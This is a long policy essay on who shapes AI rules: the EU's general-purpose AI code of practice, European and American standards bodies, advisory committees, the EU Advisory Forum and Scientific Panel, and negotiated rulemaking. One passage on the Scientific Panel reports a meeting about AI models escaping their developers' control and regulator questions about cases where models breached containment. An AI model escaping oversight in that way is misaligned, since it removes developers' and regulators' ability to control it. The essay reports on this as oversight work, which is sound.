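The campaigners' report is limited as evidence because it comes from organisations that exist to expose corporate lobbying, and several of its sources are anonymous. Not every public-interest group shared its view of the process. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), welcomed the openness it had met with since September 2024. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement to the campaigners as a possible compromise, in which civil society got a place the Act did not guarantee and providers got direct access. But the report's central fact, that one group had private sessions in every round and the others did not, comes from the Commission.

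Private sessions with providers are reasonable for discussing whether a test is feasible, which may involve some trade secrets. They are harder to justify for the list of compulsory risks, because companies have no special knowledge of whether discrimination ought to count. An agency copying this method could limit provider workshops to the measures and discuss the list of risks only in meetings open to every group. It should also circulate minutes promptly. The AI Office promised transparency about the provider workshops, but participants told the campaigners that they never received the minutes.

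### Who summarised the comments

The 13 chairs and vice-chairs could not easily read everything that nearly 1,000 participants wrote, so the Commission hired a consortium of two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and the Brussels think tank CEPS to help. Its tasks included organising meetings and, according to the campaigners' sources, reviewing or summarising written comments before the chairs used them.

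Both sides disliked the consultants' role. Padova and Thess had warned in 2024 that letting consultants screen the comments and draw conclusions from them would be a problem. The campaigners objected to the consultants' clients. Wavestone had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which works with several model providers. CEPS has large technology companies among its paying members.

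Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups took the matter in June 2025 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. A professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem. No evidence has emerged that any summary was slanted. But whoever shortens a ten-page letter to two lines decides which point the drafter sees, and commenters had no way to check the summaries. Sending each organisation the summary of its own comment, with three days to correct it, would largely solve the problem, whoever the contractor was.

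### The power to refuse to sign

Providers had another advantage, because a voluntary code achieves little if the main companies refuse to sign it. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the providers' signatures the code would be "a joke". Reporters Without Borders walked out, but a campaign group's departure does not make the code less usable, and may make it weaker.

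In Arnstein's terms, most participants were on the consultation rung, while the large providers had something close to the Philadelphia residents' power to hold up a plan. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission made this imbalance worse by measuring success by signatures. The Commission had other options, since the Act lets it formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, and every provider must obey the underlying law whether it signs or not.

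Refusing to sign also has drawbacks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), a company that does not sign the code must report what it does instead and explain how this meets the Act's requirements, for instance by comparing its measures with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. For signatories, the Commission focuses on checking whether they follow the code. Parrillo found this kind of pressure behind American guidance.

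Most of the large developers signed the code. In April 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had not signed. We cannot know whether Google would have signed a code with discrimination on the compulsory list, but Meta's early refusal shows that concessions on the text could not win over everyone.

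### Updating the code after the participants have gone home

The AI Office has committed to reviewing the code at least every two years, which would mean by July 2027, and says it may propose a streamlined procedure. It will share any changes with the signatories for their consideration and invite them to sign again. In its FAQ, the Office makes no similar promise to the other participants. There was no sign of a revised text by late November 2026, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament calling for full enforcement of the existing code.

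The AI Office has been explaining what the code means, often together with the companies, which it meets in a Signatory Taskforce. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the taskforce's meeting of 17 July covered the safety and copyright chapters. According to Digital-Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), the office said there that data on how people use a model can feed into the assessment of its risks after release. It also said that companies may rely on "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Such a clause lets a company judge its model by the danger it adds to what is already available, so a competitor's careless release could give the company a reason to relax its own precautions.

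Both statements seem to favour safety, and the office published a report of the meeting within three weeks. But outsiders had a say during the drafting on questions like how far a rival's behaviour should excuse a company. On the taskforce, only the companies can argue this question with the regulator.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) added another layer of interpretation on 28 October. It analyses the commitment under which providers must decide who in the company oversees, owns, monitors and checks systemic risk, and gives a detailed checklist for doing so. Little in such a checklist needs public debate, although it may come to matter as much to a compliance officer as the code itself.

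Outsiders have other ways to challenge the code, such as a complaint to the European Ombudswoman. She opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 after a member of the European Parliament complained that the code required less than the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act requires providers to keep current information on the energy used to develop a model, while the code allegedly allows exemptions. Her first step was to ask the Commission for an explanation, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. Such an inquiry can expose a mismatch with the statute, but it does not help someone who objects that a lawful measure is too weak.

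### The same method, a second time

The Commission has since used the method again for a code on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes a smaller process in which six independent experts led the drafting through three rounds of consultation.

| | General-purpose AI | AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | September 2024 to July 2025 | September 2025 to June 2026 |
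| Chairs and vice-chairs, or lead experts | 13 | 6 |
| Participants | Nearly 1,000 | Over 187 |
| Signatories | 28, plus xAI for one chapter (April 2026) | 266 (November 2026) |

The numbers of signatories are not comparable, because the second code also covers organisations that use AI to produce content. The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories includes Lufthansa, Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania. It also includes Meta, which refused to sign the first code, so Meta does not refuse every code.

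The second text also became less strict over the drafting rounds. National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* (2026) lists several measures that were compulsory in the first draft and optional in the final version. One was forensic detection, which identifies AI-made content from traces in the content itself. According to the final code, these tools are not yet good enough to meet the Act's quality requirements. That is a proper reason to relax a measure, and readers can check it, unlike an unexplained change between drafts.

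The Commission planned two task forces for this code as well and invited the signatories to join them. Reserving a few places for consumer groups and independent researchers would take little effort and would let some of the people who argued over the wording see how companies and officials apply it.

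## Leaving the text to standards bodies

The EU's code of practice is a stopgap until the European standards bodies produce standards for the same duties. When the law refers to such a standard, a committee of a mostly private organisation, rather than officials, writes the technical text under that organisation's own rules about who may attend and vote.

### How a private text gains legal force

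American agencies can leave the text of a rule to standards bodies through incorporation by reference. A regulation might require developers to test models according to a named edition of a standard, which then binds them as if the agency had printed it in the regulation. A 1995 federal law tells agencies to use private standards where practical instead of writing their own. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi say that direct reference to standards in legislation is widespread because it gives regulators the expertise of standards bodies without the work of recreating it.

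A federal agency that incorporates a standard normally has to hold a comment period, because it is making a binding rule. But the committee has finished the text by then, so commenters can realistically ask the agency only to accept the standard, reject it or add exceptions. Federal rules also tie the reference to one edition. If the committee later weakens its standard, the law stays the same until the agency adopts the new edition. This protects the public from changes they never heard about, but it can also leave an outdated test in force for years.

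The European Commission asks a recognised standards body to write a harmonised standard, checks the result, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the legal duties it covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that uses another method has to demonstrate compliance itself.

The EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law, even though private bodies write them. In a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor their work closely, but said it had no power to interfere in the technical content. It can refuse to recognise a bad standard and write "common specifications" instead, though it was not then planning to do so for AI. National governments and the European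 Parliament can formally object to a standard after the Commission recognises it.

### From proposal to ballot

A European standard begins as a proposal for a new project, which the national standards bodies vote on. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* sets four weeks for this vote, or up to eight where justified, and allows drafting to start during the vote. A working group of experts writes the text. The complete draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. The working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies normally hold a Formal Vote on the final text.

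The working group decides by consensus, which requires a real attempt to reconcile the arguments and no sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require everyone to agree. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) gives the example of a committee in which 15% of the participants come from civil society and most of that 15% object. The committee could still declare a consensus if nearly everyone else agreed and had seriously tried to meet the objections.

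| Stage | Who decides | How an outsider can enter | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National standards bodies, by vote | Join a national committee and argue there | Membership fee; time to follow new proposals |
| Drafting | Experts in the working group, by consensus | Go as a national body's expert, or through a recognised European organisation | Fees, travel, hotels and many hours |
| Public enquiry | National bodies vote; the working group handles comments | Send comments through a national body | Hours to read a technical draft |
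| Formal Vote | National bodies | Persuade a national committee | The same as for the proposal |
| Legal recognition | European Commission | Write to the Commission, or ask a government or the Parliament to object | Little money, but a late stage for changes |

The public enquiry is the easiest way to take part, but the working group has settled most of the text by then. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in this kind of work for a long time, told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and set the framework that everyone else works within.

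Entering the process earlier takes much more time. An expert from a non-profit told the same campaigners that getting access to the documents alone took nine months. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. Another said that civil society experts struggle to find five hours a week for standards work, while some people paid by large technology companies spend 80. At five hours a week, 18 months comes to about 390 hours, or ten full-time weeks.

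### Who writes the standards for the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC set up their Joint Technical Committee 21 in 2021, and in May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standards support the Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. They do not cover the frontier model duties in the code of practice, but the committee's work is the most thoroughly documented attempt so far to have a standards body write the technical details for an AI statute.

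Neither organisation publishes a list of the committee's members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people who appeared to take part, using LinkedIn and other public sources. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees among the 143.

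The list is incomplete. The Commission cited more than 200 experts, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites over 300, so the campaigners may have found fewer than half. They saw no reason to suspect that some members are more likely than others to mention the committee online. That seems too confident, since a consultant who sells advice on AI standards has an obvious reason to advertise a seat on the committee that writes them.

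The European Commission (2025) replied to the campaigners in January that inclusiveness was a priority. The campaigners also quote it as acknowledging that industry still made up the majority and calling this a functional feature of highly technical standards. In its reply to the Ombudsman a year later, the Commission cited a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

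The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If the 24 consultants in the campaigners' sample called themselves independent, the corporate share would fall from 55% to 38%, and the rest would be in the majority. The reply includes neither the number of responses nor a definition of "independent", and the results are on a platform that requires a login. Publishing a table that lists consultants separately would settle most of this dispute without naming anyone.

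Even a balanced working group would not control the vote, because only the national bodies vote, of which there are 34, according to Euronews (2025). Civil society representatives were 4% of the members of the French national committee on AI and two of the 89 members of the British one. A company with offices in several countries can join several national committees. One expert recalled that people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions turned out to "all have the same line manager".

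EU law requires the standards bodies to facilitate the representation of small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in all of the committee's working groups. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the small-business organisation SBS chairs the working group on risk management and quality management. The environmental organisation mostly follows the work. EU grants cover most of these organisations' costs, but ETUC's grant, which averages €366,000 a year, has to pay for its work on standards on every subject.

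These organisations are better placed than most participants in the code of practice were, because their experts attend drafting meetings and can object to a sentence before it enters the draft. But they have no vote. If ANEC persuades a working group to require a stricter test for bias, national committees with few consumer members must still approve the change.

### The fast track of October 2025

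The standards were due by August 2025, but that April CEN and CENELEC said the work would run into 2026. Wider participation may have contributed to the delay. According to slides in a Council of the European Union document, many of the committee's experts were new to standards drafting, and some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described newcomers to AI standards work reopening questions that a group had nearly settled. Large companies may have caused delay too. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that a dispute over whether to adopt an existing international standard, as American technology companies wanted, delayed work on quality management by more than a year.

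The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC responded on 30 September 2025 by postponing every new AI proposal not directly linked to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). In mid-October they asked the committee to have a small group of already active experts finish delayed drafts. They also allowed publication without a Formal Vote if the public enquiry vote was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) lists six drafts for the small group and gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for the standards.

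The pause on new proposals probably helps organisations with few staff by giving them fewer projects to follow. The drafting group is more of a problem for them, because a charity that had spent most of 2025 learning the procedure might not count as already active, while a company with full-time standards staff would. ANEC and ETUC could also meet the test, so the measure excludes newcomers but not necessarily consumers and workers.

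Dropping the Formal Vote removes a check on what happens after the enquiry. Suppose several national bodies approve a draft on the understanding that the drafters will strengthen a test for bias, and the drafters then leave the test unchanged. Those bodies could vote against the final text under the ordinary procedure, but under the fast track they have already cast their last vote, and consumer groups have lost their last chance to lobby them. CEN's reformed procedure allows four weeks for the Formal Vote, so skipping it may save just a month or two.

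CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that several committee members warned the measures could undermine consensus. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports that the standards bodies called the departure from their usual process "exceptional". An agency facing the same delay would do better to keep the final vote and limit it to passages that changed after the enquiry.

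### An American standard for frontier AI

A newer project in the United States deals directly with frontier AI. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice dated 16 June, describes INCITS 594202x, a framework for managing the unique risks of the most advanced general-purpose models, including new cyber and biological threats. ANSI accredits American standards developers, including INCITS, which will write this standard.

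The notice does not identify who proposed the project. It quotes two supporters: Rohit Israni, who chairs the INCITS committee on AI and runs the company CertientAI, and Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Meserole was also due to moderate a session on the subject at ANSI's July conference, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. The Forum is evidently close to the project, though that doesn't prove it made the proposal.

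ANSI invites people from industry, government, academia and civil society to take part, and tells them to contact INCITS. The invitation includes no fees, timetable or voting rules, so a patients' group would have to ask for all three before deciding whether to join. ANSI's general requirements offer some protection, because accredited developers must open participation to anyone directly and materially affected, avoid undue financial barriers, put drafts out for public review and allow appeals.

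They also call for a balance of interests. For safety-related standards, ANSI's traditional test is that no single interest category should hold more than a third of the votes. This limits companies less than it appears to, because the firms that make a product and the firms that buy it can count as separate categories. In a group of 30 voters, ten could come from model developers and ten from banks and software companies that use their models, leaving ten for everyone else. Anyone thinking of joining INCITS 594202x therefore has reason to ask how it will define the categories and where it will put consultants.

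The finished standard will be voluntary, but large developers could cite it in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, even if no agency or legislature has considered whether it is strict enough.

### Standards that cost money to read

Standards bodies usually sell their documents to help fund their work. This is reasonable for a screw specification, which only manufacturers need to read, but much harder to defend when the text has legal effect. If a standard costs $200 and refers to five others at the same price, a nurse would have to spend $1,200 to learn what the law requires of a diagnostic system.

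The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (March 2024). Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly about toy safety, and the Commission had refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the standards, because they form part of EU law and people must have free access to the law.

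Public.Resource.Org had also posted American standards online, and several standards bodies sued it for copyright infringement. In September 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that non-commercial posting of standards incorporated into law is fair use, a defence against a copyright claim. The American ruling gives readers less than the European one, because it protects those who publish a standard but does not oblige an agency to provide a copy. Federal law requires only that incorporated material be "reasonably available" to the people it affects, which can mean a read-only copy on a website or a visit to an office.

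Neither judgment helps people much if they want to influence a standard. The Commission reads the European ruling as giving the public free access to a standard only after its reference appears in the Official Journal, when the text is very hard to change. The Commission also told the Ombudsman that it must refuse requests for drafts, minutes and agendas, because releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

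The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, describes the law as less settled. The court had not decided whether an overriding public interest might also apply to minutes, agendas and lists of participants. The Ombudsman opened the inquiry in September 2025 after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, and her case page listed no outcome as of October 2026.

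If free access reduces a standards body's sales, the body may raise its membership fees, which would hurt charities more than Microsoft. An agency that wants to rely on a standard could avoid this by paying the body a fixed sum to publish both the standard and its enquiry-stage draft for free. The court rulings would not help with a standard that the law does not adopt, so Californians may have to buy INCITS 594202x to check what a developer means by claiming to follow it.

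### Private standards compared with regulation

Mueller and Yoo argue that private standards are the best practical way to govern AI. They claim that the system has several advantages over traditional regulation, not that it is ideal. Developers' staff know more about the technology than officials do, and agencies cannot match salaries that reach $800,000 for people with new doctorates. Open committees can include civil society, which makes the resulting standards more legitimate. Committees can also respond to new technology without going through the mandatory steps of rulemaking.

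Roberts and Ziosi are more cautious. They interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards, or work in competing institutions. They concluded that traditional standards bodies should handle established, "trailing-edge" problems, and that newer and faster institutions, such as government AI safety institutes and industry consortia, should write the detailed specifications for the "leading edge". For example, a standard might require a developer to have a process for finding dangerous capabilities, while an AI safety institute would specify how to test for them.

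Committee 21's experience only partly supports Mueller and Yoo's view of expertise. Its members had to decide whether to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission found the standard unsuitable for the AI Act's quality-management rules, partly because it defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. A company using the international definition could have weighed harm to the public against its own lost profit. An expert who sat on both committees said that nobody had challenged the definition at the international level until it came up in a regulatory setting. The international committee had ample technical knowledge, but its members had not considered whom the standard should protect.

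The American project may be better at gathering expertise. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from traditional standards bodies. The Frontier Model Forum's involvement could bring in the people who test frontier models, but it would strengthen the group that already has the most influence.

Mueller and Yoo concede that large companies can dominate standards committees, but reply that these companies also dominate comment periods. The reply is fair, since the published list of answers to NIST's request on agent security includes no consumer groups or trade unions, whereas committee 21 has both in its working groups. But these groups take part largely because EU law supports their representation and public money helps pay for it. The notice for INCITS 594202x mentions no similar support. Mueller and Yoo recommend help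 for underrepresented groups and suggest requiring consensus within each group of stakeholders. Under that rule, the civil society members who objected in their example could have stopped the decision.

The case for adaptability is the weakest of the three. Committee 21 needed about three and a half years, from the Commission's request in May 2023 to the target of late 2026. That is several times as long as the EU's code took, and longer than even New York's slow lending regulation should take. Mueller and Yoo could reply that a government commissioned these standards and tied them to a complicated statute, unlike in the voluntary system they favour. But Roberts and Ziosi say ISO standards ordinarily take 18 to 36 months. At that pace, INCITS 594202x would appear between December 2027 and June 2029.

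Writing a standard too early is also risky. Mueller and Yoo recall that in the 1980s ISO designed an elaborate set of network standards in advance, with the backing of many governments, but these lost to simpler internet protocols that engineers had already shown to work. Roberts and Ziosi similarly advise leaving new problems to others. Developers have moved first on frontier AI. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which compares company frameworks with international risk-management standards, credits the frameworks with introducing capability thresholds and triggers for evaluation.

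Roberts and Ziosi's division of labour therefore fits the timing of both cases better. However, they studied fairness in language models, not catastrophic risk, and they warn against generalising to all areas of AI. Their division could also make participation worse, because a consortium of developers can publish a test specification without holding a public enquiry, following a balance rule or offering a right of appeal. Some civil society interviewees doubted they would have meaningful influence without full participation in standards work, and an industry consortium may offer them much less.

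A well-established method can also contain a disputed value judgement. Under the American "four-fifths rule", an employer's selection process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. The calculation has been settled for decades, but one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that using a standard based on the rule would be illegal in Britain.

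An agency can reasonably take the test method from an AI safety institute and the management process from a standards body, but it should set the acceptable level of risk itself. If a standard it wants to adopt contains such a level, the agency should print that level in its notice, explain what the level would permit, and ask for comments on it separately from the rest of the standard.

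## Advisory committees, negotiated rules and funded representation

EU law helps consumer groups and trade unions take part in standards committees. An agency can similarly involve outsiders in its own work by appointing them to a standing committee, negotiating a rule with them, or paying them to take part.

### What the US law on advisory committees requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) applies when a US federal agency sets up a group that includes outsiders to give it collective advice. In fiscal year 2014, 825 such committees held 7,173 meetings and cost more than $334 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Advisory Committee Meetings Often Closed, and More from CRS* (2015). That is about $405,000 per committee.

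Before a federal advisory committee starts work, it must have a charter that states its objectives, duties, estimated cost and expected end date. Its meetings are open to the public unless an exception applies. The agency must announce them in the Federal Register and let anyone inspect the papers and minutes, subject to the exemptions in freedom of information law. Congressional Research Service's *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee in the Executive Branch* (2015) describes these duties. They would give a patients' group much more information and access than New York's law does.

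FACA also requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and in the functions the committee has to perform. Because balance depends partly on those functions, agencies have some discretion over whom they appoint. A committee made up mostly of biologists could be balanced for advice on a test protocol but not on a capability threshold. An agency that chooses to create a committee has to submit a plan for achieving balance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*.

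Outsiders have had trouble enforcing this duty. Public health groups sued the US Trade Representative because its industry advisory committees had no public health members. In 2008 a federal appeals court in California refused to decide the balance claim because it found no usable legal standard for what "fairly balanced" meant for those committees. Some other courts have been more willing to hear such claims.

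### How agencies avoid it

The easiest way around FACA is to ask for individual advice. If an official meets with a group of experts and asks each for a personal opinion, without seeking a common position, the group is generally not a committee under the Act. An agency can also move the real discussion into a subcommittee that reports to the main committee. Subcommittees have traditionally been exempt from the open-meeting rules, and the main committee can then approve their work in one short public session. The agency can also hire a contractor to assemble the panel. In 1990 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the Act did not cover a panel that a contractor had assembled for the FDA.

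Some of this is harmless, and officials would consult fewer experts if they had to charter a committee before phoning three virologists. It becomes avoidance when the same ten people meet every month and the agency's drafts follow what they agree. In December 2025 the government reissued the regulation that implements the Act (eCFR, *Federal Advisory Committee Management*, 2025), so older handbooks may be out of date and anyone challenging such an arrangement will need the current text.

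An administration can also abolish a committee, though a seat created by statute is safer. POGO's *Federal Advisory Committees*, a letter from a former member of a committee on open government, says that an executive order of February 2025 terminated several committees and asks for the open government committee to be reinstated.

Even a committee that survives may have little effect. FACA requires the president to tell Congress within a year how he will act on a presidential committee's public recommendations, or why he won't. This requirement doesn't cover ordinary agency committees, but an agency could commit in a committee's charter to respond within 60 days. Without that commitment, the clearest sign that a committee has no real influence is a growing number of unanswered recommendations. Another sign is that the committee meets just after each document comes out.

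### The EU's forum and panel

The European Commission appointed two advisory bodies under the AI Act on 1 June 2026, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Advisory Forum represents interests, while the Scientific Panel consists of independent experts on general-purpose models.

The Commission chose the forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and several European industry associations have seats, according to *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu* from the Czech outlet Lupa.cz. The legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 67*, requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests.

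Whether the Commission achieved that balance is disputed. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 members registered as non-profits and concludes that only a fifth of the seats go to groups working for rights and the public interest. ECNL is a non-profit legal centre that holds a seat itself. Its figure understates the non-commercial share because it leaves out universities, although a computer science department doesn't represent hospital patients. Readers could judge the balance for themselves if the Commission published how it classified each member.

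The forum also started late. Applications closed in September 2025, and in April 2026, 35 organisations and researchers complained that they had no timetable, according to EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026). ECNL writes that the forum was set up too late for the discussions on guidelines for high-risk systems and on the law amending the AI Act. At its second meeting, on 16 November, members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, one from the civil liberties organisation CDT Europe and one from a Portuguese data company. They then split into groups to discuss AI companions or AI agents, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The law requires only two meetings a year. At that minimum, members will meet four times in their two-year term, and they have already spent two meetings largely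 on getting started.

A more lasting weakness is that the forum may give opinions "at the request of" the Commission or the AI Board, which represents the member states. Article 67 gives the forum no express right to issue one unasked and does not require the Commission to reply. The Commission must, however, consult the forum when it asks standards bodies for a new standard or writes common specifications itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). The three European standards bodies are permanent members of the forum, so they will be advising on requests addressed to them.

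The Scientific Panel has 60 members and considerably more power. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets it decide by majority to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk. The office must process the alert within two weeks and either close it or consider formal measures, such as demanding information from the developer. If at least a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the office to obtain a developer's documents, but only the member leading the task and two contributors may read them.

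The panel has also been busier than the forum. After a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control, it contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment and what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. This is a clearer contribution than any known so far from the forum. But the questions helped an investigation rather than standard-setting, and the panel's work on evaluation methods was still being planned in late November.

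Members may not work for a provider or hold a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. The regulation does not expressly bar a member whose university laboratory receives a developer's grant, though the member would have to declare an interest that might reasonably seem to compromise their independence. These declarations are worth reading because developers in this field supply money, computing time and early access to models. The Commission pays members who lead or contribute to tasks that the AI Office requests, so an expert who prepares an alert on the panel's own initiative may not be paid.

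Several members, including Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Matthias Samwald, also helped lead the drafting of the code of practice, so they know the text thoroughly. But a campaigner who lost the argument about discrimination in 2025 will find some of the same people advising on how well the code works.

The EU has therefore assigned representation and access to information to different bodies. The panel can learn a great deal about a model, but its members were not chosen to decide what risk Europeans should bear. The forum has a better claim to discuss that question but lacks comparable access to the evidence. It would help both bodies to hold a joint session before any guidance on thresholds, where the panel presents whatever it can disclose.

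### California's board that never met

California almost created a body with much greater control over the text. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have set up a Board of Frontier Models within the Government Operations Agency, independent of the Department of Technology.

The final bill provided for nine members. The governor would have appointed five, with state senate confirmation: one member from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four, including academics. The bill reserved no seat for consumers, patients or workers, although legislative leaders could have used one of their seats to represent these groups.

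By January 2027 the Government Operations Agency would have had to update the definition of a covered model, set binding audit requirements and issue guidance on preventing harm, according to CIO Dive. Its regulations would have needed the board's approval to take effect, so on these the members would have decided with the agency instead of advising it, which Arnstein would have counted as real power. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. The board was not the reason for the veto, but California's later law, SB 53, has no equivalent, and the approval power disappeared with little discussion.

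| | EU Advisory Forum | EU Scientific Panel | California's proposed board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 174 | 60 | 9 |
| Basis for a seat | Interest and expertise | Personal expertise; independence from providers | Mostly expertise, plus industry and open-source seats |
| Power | Opinions on request; compulsory consultation on requests for standards | Advice, alerts and requests for documents | Approval of regulations |
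| Work by November 2026 | Rules, co-chairs, first discussions | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic; planning of further work | None; vetoed |

The board's power to approve regulations would have given interest groups a reason to compete over its membership. Five of the nine members could have blocked a regulation, and a governor friendly to industry would have picked five. Staggered terms and a seat for a consumer representative would have reduced the risk of industry control.

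### Negotiating the rule

In negotiated rulemaking, representatives of affected interests try to agree on a draft rule before the agency proposes it. The US Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 sets out the procedure, which is optional for most agencies.

Negotiated rulemaking usually begins with a convener, a neutral person who interviews the likely parties and reports on whether an agreement is realistic. The agency then publishes a notice listing the interests it has identified and the people it proposes to represent them. Anyone who feels left out has at least 30 days to object or apply for a seat. The committee normally has no more than 25 members, including at least one from the agency, and is subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA).

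Consensus means that every interest represented agrees, unless the committee adopts another definition. This is much stricter than consensus in a standards committee, which can in effect outvote a determined minority. If the members reach consensus, the agency should base its proposal on their text as far as its legal duties allow. It must still publish the proposal for comment, and it may change its mind. In 1996 a federal appeals court rejected student loan servicers' argument that the Department of Education had to keep a promise to follow a negotiating committee's consensus. Judges also owe a negotiated rule no more deference than any other rule.

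Supporters expected negotiation to save time and prevent lawsuits. Cary Coglianese tested this in *Assessing Consensus* (1997), which covered the 35 negotiated rules that federal agencies had completed by the end of 1996. His detailed comparison focused on the EPA, which had negotiated the most rules. The EPA's negotiated rules took a little under three years on average, compared with about three years for its rules in general. Opponents challenged six of the 12 negotiated EPA rules (50%) in court, compared with 26% of EPA rules under two major statutes and 35% of significant EPA rules.

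With only twelve rules in the sample, two fewer lawsuits would have brought the rate down to 33%. Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped to develop the method, replied that Coglianese had counted idle periods as negotiating time and treated minor or quickly settled lawsuits as failures. Agencies also chose which rules to negotiate, and may have picked unusually contentious ones. Still, those who promised large savings had to prove them, and Coglianese found none. He plausibly attributed this to the new disputes that negotiation creates, such as who gets a seat and whether the final rule matches the agreement.

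*Regulatory Negotiation versus Conventional Rule Making* (2000), by Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin, draws on interviews with about 150 people who had taken part in eight negotiated EPA rules and six conventional ones. Those who had negotiated were more satisfied with the rule and reported learning more. This is decent evidence that negotiation works better for the people who take part. It can't show that people who didn't take part were better served, because the study didn't interview them.

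The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 requires an agency to consider whether a rule will significantly affect a limited number of identifiable interests. Five frontier AI developers easily meet that criterion, but the rule would also affect nearly everyone else, and no organisation can agree to anything on their behalf. The agency would have to pick their representatives, and if a patients' group accepted a lax threshold, others could still object.

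Unanimity gives such a group's refusal the same weight as a developer's, but the group loses more if talks fail. If no rule follows, the developers keep selling their models under their own frameworks, while the patients have done months of unpaid work for nothing. The two sides are more evenly matched if developers also have something to lose. In the 1980s, makers of wood stoves negotiated national pollution limits with the EPA, states and environmental groups, partly because they feared a different standard in every state. AI developers have the same fear. An agency could use it by announcing at the start that it will propose a specified, stricter rule on a fixed date if the talks fail.

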